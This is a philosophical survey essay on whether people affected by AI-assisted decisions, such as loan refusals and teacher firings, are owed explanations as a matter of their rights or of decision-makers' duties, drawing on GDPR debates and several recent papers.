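# Whether explanations of AI-based decisions are better grounded in moral duties or in rights

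## What the dispute is about

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about people. When such a decision goes against someone, many philosophers and lawyers think that somebody owes an explanation, but they disagree about why. Some base the explanation on a right of the affected person, and others on the duties of the decision-maker. Those who start from duties also disagree about whether the decision-maker owes the explanation to that person, to the public or to nobody in particular.

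In an invented case, an applicant who earns 30,000 a year and has debts of 12,000 asks a bank for a loan. The bank runs the application through a model it bought from an outside firm, a program trained on past loans to estimate how likely a borrower is to stop paying. The model gives the applicant a default probability of 0.31, which is above the bank's cut-off of 0.25. A loan officer sees the score and approves the refusal.

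The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The loan officer is the operator, the person who uses the system's output to make or approve that decision. The bank is the deployer and the outside firm is the developer. The officer, the bank and the firm might each owe an explanation, because the officer approved the refusal, the bank set the cut-off, and the firm chose how the model would learn. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count both developers and deployers as decision-makers.

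The applicant is the obvious candidate to receive an explanation. The public is another, since a bank that lends and refuses on a large scale has power over many lives. The officer may also need an explanation from the bank or the firm, to know what they are endorsing when they sign. Cofone and Strandburg add competitors, who could use information about the model to copy it or improve on it. Even if the bank owes rival lenders nothing, anything it tells the public also reaches them.

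### Opacity

A system is opaque to someone when secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity hides its workings from that person. Burrell (2016) distinguishes these three causes in *How the machine thinks*, and all three could apply to a single refusal. The bank may keep its cut-off secret. If it published the model's code, the applicant, like most people, could not read it. The firm's own engineers may not know why the model scores this application 0.31 rather than 0.24.

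The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, keeps secrecy as a category, drops lack of expertise as a separate one, and splits technical difficulty in two. First, some systems are too complex for any one person to understand fully, even when nobody is hiding anything. Second, models that learn from data are often inscrutable because they weigh relations among enormous numbers of variables and can contain sudden jumps. For example, a slightly higher income might, at some point on the scale, raise a borrower's predicted risk.

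Opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system, so the same model can be opaque to an applicant and fairly clear to the firm that uses it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds. Opacity is "shallow" when the bank could find out the reasons for a decision but tells the customer only that the system has decided. In standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either, and in "deep" opacity they could not find them out however hard they tried.

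What the bank must do to explain a decision depends on why the decision is opaque. If the bank is keeping its reasons secret, the applicant is asking it to disclose something it already knows, but if the model is too complex to understand, the bank has to find the reasons out. It might run a post-hoc method, a separate program that approximates the opaque model after the fact, or it might have to use a simpler model in the first place. The bank therefore has a better excuse for not explaining when it is unable to than when it is unwilling, unless it bought an inexplicable model knowing that people would ask for explanations.

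Real cases tend to mix the two. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating schoolteachers, and used its scores to help decide whom to fire. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) reports that the model was complex and proprietary, and that fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

Cofone and Strandburg are suspicious of the usual excuses for not explaining decisions. Companies defend deliberate secrecy by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will "game" the system, which Cofone and Strandburg use to mean winning a good outcome one does not deserve. By that definition, an applicant who moves debt into a relative's name is gaming the system, but one who learns the cut-off and pays off half the debt is not. They also think that people overstate technical opacity, because a firm can disclose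 a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, such as the characteristics of its training data.

### What the bank might say

Suppose the bank is willing to talk. Vredenburgh distinguishes three types of explanation it could give.

A causal explanation gives the cause of the refusal: "The model scored your application at 0.31, and our system marks everything above 0.25 for refusal."

An explanation by motivating reasons, which Vredenburgh calls intentional, gives the reason that actually led someone to a decision. An example is "The officer turned you down because a 31 per cent chance of default seemed too high."

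An explanation by normative reasons gives considerations that count in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone had them in mind. For example, a lender might say, "With debts of 12,000 and an income of 30,000, you are at real risk of falling behind on repayments, and that is a good reason not to lend to you."

Motivating and normative reasons often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for it and the minister's own reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is no reason for a minister to do it. Similarly, a loan officer might refuse an applicant because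 of a dislike of the applicant's accent. The applicant's debt would still be a good reason to refuse, but it would not be the officer's reason, and a bank that cited it would be giving a justification that nobody had acted on.

Some causes are not reasons in either sense. Suppose an application was refused because a clerk typed 12,000 where the form had 1,200. The error would explain the refusal, and it would be the explanation the applicant most needed, but it would not count in favour of the refusal and would not have motivated anyone to refuse.

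Müller says the aim is to let the people who use an AI system explain their own decisions, and that nobody expects the system to explain its reasoning. The motivating reasons then belong to the officer and to whoever at the bank picked 0.25. This is a better account than the one in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, where Brand and Nannini (2023) write of the "motivating reasons" behind an AI system's prediction. Their wording is loose at best, since a program can compute 0.31 without taking anything to count in favour of anything. If the officer simply went along with the score, the true explanation is "I refused you because the system told me to", which is a motivating reason even though Brand and Nannini regard it as superficial.

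The explanation an applicant should get depends on its purpose. Lazar illustrates the general point with a Lego model of Hogwarts, where someone who wants to build one needs to know how the builder did it. Similarly, an applicant who plans to reapply next year wants to know the cut-off and what affected the score. One who suspects prejudice wants to know the officer's motivating reasons. Müller holds that people who ask "why?" after a refusal want a justification in terms of reasons, and not only a cause. That seems to explain the applicant's indignation better than it explains what the applicant needs for planning. Lazar groups motivating and justifying reasons together as "normative explanation", which obscures the case of the officer with the wrong motive.

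### Rights and duties

The word "right" covers several things, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) pulled apart. The one at issue here is the claim-right, a right that another party do something. An employee's right to wages is a standard example. The definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives in nearly these words, is:

A has a claim against B that B do X if and only if B owes A a duty to do X.

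If A is the applicant, B is the bank and X is "explain the refusal", the result is a claim-right to explanation. A mere liberty is weaker. The applicant is at liberty to ask the bank why, because asking breaks no duty, but the bank is free to ignore the request. Vredenburgh insists on a claim-right because, with only a liberty, people would get explanations only when decision-makers felt like giving them.

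The duty in the formula is a directed duty, which May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines as a duty that an agent owes to some party, who would be wronged if the agent broke it. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the direction matters in practice after the duty is broken, because the party to whom it was owed is the proper one to receive an apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If the bank owes the applicant an explanation and keeps silent, a regulator may fine the bank but cannot forgive it on the applicant's behalf.

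An undirected duty is owed to no one in particular. Cruft (2026), in *What are Duties?*, gives as typical examples the duty not to damage rock formations and the duty of general beneficence, but notes that some philosophers think even these are owed to someone. In the loan case, one might hold that a bank should be able to explain its decisions as part of lending responsibly. On this view, a bank that couldn't do so would act wrongly but would not wrong the applicant. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system in which all duties were like this. They were just and reasonable, but nobody owed them to the individuals they protected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, Feinberg thought such a world would be morally lacking even if everyone in it behaved well, because no one could claim good treatment as their due.

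Someone can receive something that is owed to someone else. In an example Cruft borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the British state owes child benefit to parents, who are the ones it wrongs by withholding payment, even though the child's well-being grounds the duty. Similarly, the bank might owe it to the public to send the applicant its explanatory letter, or owe it to the applicant to open its files to an auditor.

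Correlativity is the thesis that the formula always holds, so that claim-rights and directed duties come in matching pairs. Not everyone accepts it. Gratitude seems to be a duty owed to a benefactor, but Cruft thinks it is a mistake to say that the benefactor has a right to thanks. As an example of a right without a matching duty, the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick pointed to children who acquire a legal right to a share of a dead parent's estate before a court has appointed the executor who will have the duty to pay them. These are real difficulties for the thesis, but they differ from the case of the bank and its applicant, where a right and a duty do seem to arise together.

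All of this applies to both moral and legal rights. A statute, a court or a contract creates a legal right, while a moral right rests on moral reasons and can exist even where no law recognizes it. In the United States, a person who is refused a loan has a legal right to specific reasons, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the country has no general right to explanation.

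### Where the phrase came from

The expression "right to explanation" became common because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Researchers, government bodies and the press repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it was wrong.

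The text gives both sides something to work with. Article 22 grants a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision or the person explicitly consents. Even then the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" is missing from that list. It appears in Recital 71, but recitals belong to the preamble and are not themselves law. Articles 13 to 15, meanwhile, require "meaningful information about the logic involved". (The loan officer's approval adds a complication of its own, since it invites the reply that the refusal was not "solely" automated.)

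Much of the dispute is about when an explanation is given and what it covers, as Kim and Routledge (2021) set out in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. Before a decision, the bank can describe only how its system works in general, because there is no refusal to explain yet. Afterwards, it can also explain the particular refusal. Wachter and colleagues found only a limited "right to be informed" in the regulation, which amounts to little more than the general description given in advance. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, "but nor is such a right illusory", and pointed to Articles 13 to 15.

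A general description of how an algorithm works can tell the person affected very little about their own case. In 2019 Jamie Hansson received a credit limit on the new Apple Card that was one-twentieth of her husband's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, stated that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge treat this statement as an explanation of how the process worked for all applicants, whereas she needed to know which features had produced her own limit.

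They also separate the legal question of whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation from the moral question of whether there is a right that the law ought to recognise. They think the two camps are closer on the moral question, since even the sceptics complain that the regulation does not clearly state such a right.

### A puzzle about the choice

Brand and Nannini object to basing explanation on rights alone. They argue that moral duties "take precedence over rights" and quote the French philosopher Simone Weil: "The notion of obligation comes before that of rights". Yet they also accept May's remark that a claim-right and its corresponding directed duty are one relation, seen from the right-holder's side or the duty-bearer's. They concede in a footnote that some duties may match no claim-right, but they set those duties aside.

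Suppose one reader of the refusal letter says that the applicant has a right to an explanation from the bank, and another says that the bank has a duty to the applicant to explain itself. By the formula, each statement is true exactly when the other is, and both require the bank to tell the applicant the same thing. Saying that the bank owes its explanation to the public instead does not obviously separate the two views, because by the same formula the public then has a claim to it. If every claim-right has a matching duty, it is unclear how choosing one as the basis for explanations would differ from choosing the other.

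## The case for a right held by the person decided about

Whether or not rights and duties always come in pairs, anyone who says that the loan applicant has a right to an explanation must say what gives the applicant that right. The most developed answer is Vredenburgh's, in *The Right to Explanation*, and it does not depend on anything specific to AI. She opens with Josef K., who in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* is arrested and, a year later, executed without ever learning the charge. In her view, an opaque bureaucracy does people much the same harm as an opaque algorithm.

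### A test for rights

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what other people or institutions may decide at their discretion. The right to freedom of association, for instance, stops officials from choosing whom a citizen may meet. Such limits burden whoever has to respect them, so she sets three conditions for a right. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

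"Tolerable" has a technical meaning here, taken from Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory on which a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Applying the test means comparing the complaints people would have in a world without the right to those they would have in a world with it, including the complaints of the officials and managers who must do the explaining.

Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, for example while they are writing their rules. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, for example by spending two years on a qualification that an employer requires. Accountability is the ability to challenge a mistake or unfair treatment afterwards. Josef K. has none of these abilities. Planning also depends on accountability,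 since two years of study are hard to justify if the employer can lose the certificate and nobody can make the employer reconsider.

### Institutions people cannot avoid

Not everyone whose choices affect us has to support these abilities. Vredenburgh argues that the interest becomes weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, the people at the top write the rules and have discretion in applying them, so they can act for bad reasons. They also know little about the people the rules affect, and those people know little about the rules.

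An institution is non-voluntary if it has inescapable coercive power, as a court does, or if it provides goods so important that avoiding it is not a realistic choice. An applicant can avoid one bank, but cannot easily avoid all of them in a society where people need credit to buy a home.

Such institutions need informed self-advocacy to be legitimate and fair. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the rule. Competition for jobs is fair only if all candidates are equally able to find out what the employer wants. For Vredenburgh, people have an interest in informed self-advocacy because they live in societies run by large organisations, not because it is part of human nature, as the interest in staying alive is.

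The power and complexity that make the interest weighty also threaten it, and algorithms add to the threat. Some online platforms automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a set level. Her main example is the teachers in Washington. In 2009 only eight per cent of the city's eighth-graders were at grade level in mathematics, so the city had good reason to look for its weakest teachers. But when it fired people partly because of their IMPACT scores, the mathematics teacher Sarah Bax asked how it could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". A teacher who does not know how the model works cannot object to its standards, teach in a way that meets them, or show that a score is wrong.

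### What the person is owed

Different abilities call for different explanations. For representation and accountability, Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the relevant rule and the main normative reasons for it. Her example is American administrative law, which requires agencies to publish their reasons for a proposed rule and invite comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission sought comments on repealing its "net neutrality" rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all transmissions of data equally, many citizens would not have understood the question, and most of the rest would not have known what to consider in answering it.

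To plan, people need causal information, by which Vredenburgh means general facts about what tends to produce the outcome the rules reward. For a lender, that outcome is repayment. The bank would tell the applicant that it refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25 per cent, that it looks at debt relative to income, and that people who reduce their debts are more likely to repay. It would not have to trace how the model arrived at 0.31.

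She prefers explanations that cite the causes of repayment to ones that cite the quirks of the model, partly because the latter are easier to game. A university that learns recreational facilities raise its ranking may build a gym that does its students little good. If it learns what makes students better off, helping them may be the easiest way to raise its rank.

This preference has a drawback, because models trained on past data often rely on features that predict repayment without causing it. If the bank's model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, an applicant could follow good advice about debt, become a safer borrower and still be refused. Vredenburgh asks the bank to disclose its rules as well as the causes, but a high-level rule that left out the postcode would not help this applicant.

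### Why evidence is not enough

The second condition is that explanations protect people better than alternatives such as plain evidence of wrongdoing. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

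Behm was able to file a formal complaint after a tip from a friend, without an explanation from any employer, and a tip is much easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position whose fathers, unlike his, are not lawyers would never have complained, because they would not have seen what was objectionable about the test. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, they need to know why the employer thinks the score matters.

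This is a good reply for lone applicants. It is weaker when a regulator can audit the test and take the employer to court, because the regulator does not need rejected applicants to notice anything. Vredenburgh also says that discrimination may be special, and that the example does not show that employers owe an explanation for all or even most of their decisions.

### A dilemma about cost

The third condition causes the most trouble. An explanation has to be both true and usable. A simple one may leave out too much to help, while a detailed one is useless to people who cannot afford an expert. The bank could tailor each explanation to the person, but it would have to gather data about what every applicant wants and understands, and document its decisions in detail. So the explanations seem either too abstract to use or too burdensome to demand.

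Vredenburgh answers that people are owed high-level descriptions of the rules, and experts to help them free of charge. She draws on what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls "functional transparency", which means knowing the rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs, without knowing how the code carries them out or what happened in a particular run. For a neural network, engineers can get such rules from a post-hoc approximation, after testing whether its outputs match the network's on new cases. The bank can then keep using the network to make decisions and use the approximation to explain them. As evidence that the burden is bearable, she points out that British guidance on workplace discipline already calls for clear rules and records of the reasons for any action.

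So general a description may not be enough for anyone to correct a mistake. Her best example comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlements depended on people's income in each fortnight, but the algorithm spread their annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earns 26,000 in the first half of the year, at 2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the second half. Averaging assigns this person an income of 1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. (The preprint of Vredenburgh's article has the algorithm dividing by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights.) Suppose also that the benefit is 600 a fortnight for people with no income and 200 for people who earn 1,000, which are invented figures. The claimant correctly drew 600 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The algorithm calculates that only 200 was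 due each time and generates a demand for 13 × 400 = 5,200, none of which the claimant owes.

After public campaigns released the system's general method, people could correct mistaken notices without knowing how it had handled their own files. Anyone who had worked for half the year could see the error from the rule alone. But this is an easy case, because the fault lay in the rule and the rule was a single arithmetic division.

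The case of the clerk who typed 12,000 instead of 1,200 is harder. An applicant who hears that the bank weighs debt against income might suspect a mistake, but could not find it without seeing the figures. Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to say why a decision is appropriate under the rules, and a bank that did this by citing debts of 12,000 would expose the error. But she also says that they need not give extensive details of the actual process, so whether the applicant can find the error depends on how much detail the bank includes.

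She does not think people usually need the motivating reasons behind a decision, even to detect prejudice. Motives are hard to discover, so US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns instead. The EEOC's rule of thumb treats a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, the procedure becomes suspect when it hires fewer than 40 of every 100 women who apply. The employer then has to justify the procedure, whatever the interviewers' motives were.

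The free experts are meant to make general explanations usable. When Indiana piloted automated decisions about welfare eligibility, people received denial notices that gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker and learned that a signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. A caseworker can explain the notice and also argue the client's side. An expert who sees many clients can also notice patterns, and fifty rejections like Kyle Behm's might be much stronger evidence than his alone.

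In effect, Vredenburgh would have an adviser, rather than the bank, give most of the personal part of the explanation. Somebody still has to pay the adviser, who may know no more about the model than the bank discloses. But this is cheaper than having every decision-maker give personal explanations, because most of what an adviser has to learn is about the institution and applies to every client.

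Some systems may be so complex that any high-level description of them is inaccurate. For these systems, Vredenburgh argues that what the right requires depends on the stakes. If a decision imposes a serious harm or takes away an entitlement, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes a benefit such as a job, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that all the competitors are equally well placed. The free expert might itself be an AI system. Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement, which fits the American practice of requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal but employers to give them only when there is evidence of discrimination. The strength of a person's claim to an explanation also depends on the surrounding society. If banks had to use several different scoring models, a refusal under one of them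 would matter less, and the applicant would have a weaker claim to a personal explanation.

### Trust after incomplete consent

Kim and Routledge start from the applicant's acceptance of the bank's terms. In the standard form of consent, A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain explanation. Informed consent therefore entitles A to an explanation beforehand. It is difficult to show that it also entitles A to one afterwards.

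Kim and Routledge defend a right to explanation by arguing that consent to a learning system is incomplete. A company cannot say in advance everything it will do with people's data, because the system changes as new data come in and the company finds unplanned uses. A person can therefore reasonably consent only by trusting the company about the uses it cannot yet specify. When the company asks for consent, it invites that trust, much as someone making a promise does, and becomes answerable for it. Because trust should not be blind, the company must also offer some sign that it will answer for what it does. Kim and Routledge propose a readiness to explain itself afterwards as that sign.

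Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a decision has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial" explanation, because they need to know who should put things right and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. The right to an "updating" explanation requires no harm. Kim and Routledge compare the person who holds it to a patient who agrees to have tissue removed and should later be able to veto its use in research. This second right extends even to people about whom nobody has made a decision. Users who prove they are human by picking out traffic lights in Google's reCAPTCHA test may be helping to train vision systems for cars or military drones, and Kim and Routledge think these users are entitled to know that.

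Kim and Routledge also say exactly what an explanation might contain, at least for a linear model. Such a model multiplies each of a person's characteristics (x) by a weight (β) and adds up the results:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights, and is the same for everyone. A specific explanation lists the largest products of weight and characteristic for one person. Suppose the bank's model estimates risk like this, with debt and income in thousands:

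risk = 0.25 + 0.02 × debt − 0.005 × income − 0.01 × years of credit history

With three years of credit history, the applicant's risk is 0.25 + 0.24 − 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.31. The specific explanation is that debt added 0.24, more than income and credit history together took off. The applicant can work out that paying off slightly more than 3,000 would have brought the score below the cut-off. Someone who actually owed 1,200 would also see that the debt figure was wrong. The generic explanation helps with neither, and it can mislead because the size of a weight depends on the units. A year of credit history has twice the weight of a thousand in income, yet income changed this applicant's score five times as much. Most modern learning systems are not linear, as Kim and Routledge acknowledge, and their outputs do not divide so neatly into a contribution from each factor.

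The argument depends on consent, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or where there is good reason to do without it. A court does not ask defendants to agree to their sentences, and a welfare office may be entitled to check incomes without permission. The argument therefore applies better to a credit card company than to the Australian government. Another difficulty is that people click "accept" on terms they have not read, from companies they do not trust. Kim and Routledge reply that they are describing what informed consent presupposes, not how users feel, but then many of those clicks may not be informed consent.

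### Agency and autonomy

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, argue that a person's claim to an explanation does not depend on whether a machine made the decision. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones to say that you have heart problems and need surgery, without explaining further. You would have as much to complain about as if a program had made the diagnosis. A machine also never decides entirely alone, since people chose its training data, set its thresholds and put it to use. Their involvement helps the case for a right, because a claim has to be against someone.

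Jongepier and Keymolen argue that what matters is "deliberative agency", the ability to form judgements and plans based on one's own reasons. This ability requires knowledge. A patient who does not know the chances of recovery, for example, cannot properly decide about surgery. People do not have a claim to all useful knowledge, but Jongepier and Keymolen suggest that a claim arises when some person or institution is responsible for providing the knowledge and it bears on beliefs or goals that are important to someone's identity or way of life. The explanation must then give reasons, because a technical account of the software would not help the patient choose.

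One argument for this right draws a comparison with lying. Someone who borrows money with no intention of repaying it gets the lender to agree to a loan when the money is really a gift. The lender never had the chance to decide whether to give the money away. A patient whose doctor will not explain a recommendation is in a similar position. The comparison helps to show how silence could wrong the patient, and not merely be bad practice. But a liar creates a false belief, while a silent doctor leaves the patient uninformed. That wrongs the patient only if the doctor had a responsibility to explain, so the argument depends mainly on establishing that responsibility.

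The right they describe is very broad and includes knowing why a friend or partner is late. Yet they consider news of a closed roundabout too trivial to be owed, even if not knowing makes someone late for a meeting. It is hard to see why the friend's reasons should matter more. The stricter standard is more plausible, and it still covers surgery, dismissal and most refusals of credit.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, describes a case in which the lack of an explanation is the only thing to complain about. Suppose a government chooses all its staff with a system called GOV-1, which picks better candidates than any human panel could. It is fair, people trust it, and rejected applicants can have their cases reconsidered without it. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for higher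 grades, go on an international exchange or stay active in the student union. This opacity makes it harder for the student to plan a life, even though GOV-1 has made no mistake about them. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to reach a goal if they had no way of knowing how to reach it.

On this view, people need to know which changes in the input reliably change the output. It helps applicants to know that almost nobody gets the job without a degree, but not that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of a small group by 0.02 per cent. A list of the nodes that an application activated would be true but useless. Vaassen also wants people to have several options, since one applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job and another to move house.

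Vaassen and Vredenburgh disagree about what to tell the applicant. Vredenburgh would explain what makes people repay loans, and Vaassen would explain what makes the system approve them. If the model lowers scores for certain postcodes, only Vaassen's explanation reveals it. But Vaassen admits that publishing the criteria may help those who can most easily buy what the system rewards. It can also make the criteria less reliable. If students learn that GOV-1 favours debate club members, they may join for the sake of the application, and membership will be weaker evidence of their skill in argument. Vredenburgh's approach guards against this, but people learn less from it about the system they face. Neither approach offers both advantages when a model relies heavily on features that do not cause the outcome.

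Vaassen complained that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act required transparency towards the organisations using AI but not towards the people affected. But Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them, as Douglas (2025) sets out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*.

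### How far each right reaches

*On the scope of the right to explanation* (Fritz, 2024) is about how far the right extends. The four grounds lead to quite different answers.

| Ground | Who holds the right | What it covers | What the holder can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | People subject to hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid | High-stakes decisions, with or without AI | Rules and reasons, causes of the relevant outcomes, expert help |
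| Trust (Kim and Routledge) | People who consented to the use of their data | Harmful decisions and later uses of the data | What happened and why, and updates on request |
| Deliberative agency (Jongepier and Keymolen) | Anyone whose important plans depend on the answer | Significant choices by others, with or without AI | The reasons for the choice |
| Autonomy (Vaassen) | People affected, including future applicants | Life-changing decisions, with or without AI | Reliable ways to change the outcome |

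A refused loan applicant could appeal to all four arguments, but each would require a different explanation, so it would be a mistake to treat them as strengthening the same right. If the arguments are sound, some of them support a right for many more people than those who have received a decision. The student hoping to satisfy GOV-1 has not applied for anything yet, so is not a decision subject, and someone who identifies traffic lights for Google may never become one.

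### Why a claim and not just good conduct

A well-run bank might explain its refusals even if no one had a right to an explanation, but Washington's school district did not explain its scores to the teachers it fired. Such a right is useful when an institution would rather not answer, and Jongepier and Keymolen describe it as a way to "summon the human behind the machine".

Even a well-meaning institution may need the people it decides about to help find its mistakes. The Australian claimant knew which fortnights had brought in no pay, but an official who carefully checked the calculation against the government's own rule would have arrived at 1,000 a fortnight every time. Vredenburgh argues that individuals are often the best judges of their own interests. In a case like this, they also know the facts better than the institution does.

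Critics deny that these considerations amount to a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve its purpose. Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy alone cannot ground such a right.

The defenders' own proposals also raise a difficulty, because much of what they ask for is the same for everybody. A bank could publish its rules, its reasons and the usual causes of default on its website, and applicants could plan accordingly without making an individual claim. But an applicant could not learn from the website that the bank has the wrong figure for their debts, or get an apology for the error. The argument for an individual claim is strongest for these personal explanations, but Vredenburgh cuts them back to keep the burden tolerable.

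## The case that explanation belongs to duties people owe each other

Brand and Nannini start with the loan officer rather than the applicant. They ask what the officer must be able to do to owe anyone anything, and argue that approving scores from a system the officer does not understand undermines that ability. In their view, explanations matter because they restore it.

They do not number their premises, but the argument runs as follows:

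1. A moral duty binds people only under an authority that both parties share, the one who owes the duty and the one who can claim it.
2. Two parties share an authority only if they could swap roles and still accept the same reasons, and only if they can exchange reasons with each other.
3. An AI system can do neither, so it cannot owe the applicant anything, and the duty stays with the human operator.
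4. An operator who endorses an opaque output has no reason to share except that the system said so, and acts as the system's instrument.
5. An explanation shows the operator what supports the output, so that the operator can adopt those reasons or reject them.
6. Explanations therefore help operators to remain agents who can owe duties to the people they decide about.

### Where the premises come from

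The first premise draws on the American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that an objective duty has authority over everyone involved, including anyone who may later be in either position. For example, one person can invoke French law against another only if it applies to the other, and whoever invokes it supposes that it binds them too. Brand and Nannini contrast this with Hume's view, which they summarise as the idea that duties are social contracts based on power.

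Brand and Nannini support the second premise with their own banking example. The owner of a small business asks a bank to judge a loan application on merit alone. For this to be more than a preference, the owner must accept that a bank employee who came asking for a loan could demand the same. Brand and Nannini call this "reciprocity". They cite Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* alongside Korsgaard for the general idea, but they don't use it to support any particular step. Darwall ties moral obligation to people's standing to make demands of one another, which fits the part about exchanging reasons better than the part about swapping roles.

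The third premise borrows a point from Peter Asaro's writing on autonomous weapons, that machines do not justify their actions by moral norms as humans do. Brand and Nannini add that machines lack the vulnerability, such as fear of death and feelings of insecurity, that shapes how people reason about what to do.

The fourth goes back to Korsgaard, who describes human beings as "thinkers of our thoughts and the originators of our actions". Someone who gives money to a friend, for example, acts as an agent by seeing that the friend is in need and thinking it important to help. Similarly, a bank employee acts as an agent by noticing that an applicant's income is high relative to their debts and lending on the principle that borrowers should be able to repay. An employee who approves a loan based on an unexplained score neither notices such facts about the applicant nor applies such a principle.

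### What they claim, and who gets the explanation

Brand and Nannini say that explainable AI is "not merely" a right but also part of people's moral duties. They do not deny that applicants have a right to an explanation, but they see duties as the basis on which rights are upheld. Their conclusion goes a little further and treats explainable AI itself as that basis. This fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which values explanations only as a means of helping people who already have duties.

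Brand argues in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* that explanations let people justify what they do, which enables them to be responsible for it, and that their responsibility keeps the system under meaningful human control.

The first person to receive an explanation is therefore the officer. Someone at the bank, or at the firm that built the model, would have to tell the officer that debt added 0.24 to the applicant's estimated risk, and the officer could then consider whether that was a good reason to refuse. Vredenburgh's right would give information to the applicant and an adviser, whereas none of the six steps gives the applicant any.

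The argument is also meant to be general. Brand had already studied the moral value of explanation at public service postal banks in *Exploring the Moral Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Brand and Nannini class that study as empirical ethics about public financial institutions and say that duties of explanation still lacked a universal grounding. A postal bank might owe its customers explanations because of its public mission, which a private lender does not share. But if the need for explanations comes from what any moral duty requires, it applies to both.

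### Must the parties be human?

Brand and Nannini are inconsistent about who can swap roles. They first say that the reasons behind a duty must hold for "any rational being", whatever its role, but then say that both parties must be human, at least where humans are involved. A machine that could understand reasons and act on them might meet the first condition but could never meet the second.

Shared reasons seem to be enough for one party to have duties to another. A male doctor has duties to a pregnant patient although he will never be pregnant, seemingly because he can understand her reasons and would accept them in her place. Trading places only has to be imaginable, and Brand and Nannini themselves call the exchange "conceptual". It is not obvious why a sufficiently capable machine could not imagine it too.

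Their best reply is that the swap matters because the decision-maker is vulnerable too. An officer who agrees that applicants deserve a fair hearing accepts a rule that could one day harm or protect the officer too. A machine with no home to lose could agree to any rule about mortgages without risk, so we would learn little from its agreement. Brand continues in this direction in *Put Yourself in My Shoes* (2025), listed on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople. The paper appeals to reciprocity and vulnerability in discussing people who prefer human advice even when they know an algorithm performs better. Most of the literature treats this preference as a bias, but Brand thinks supporters and sceptics of algorithms speak different moral languages.

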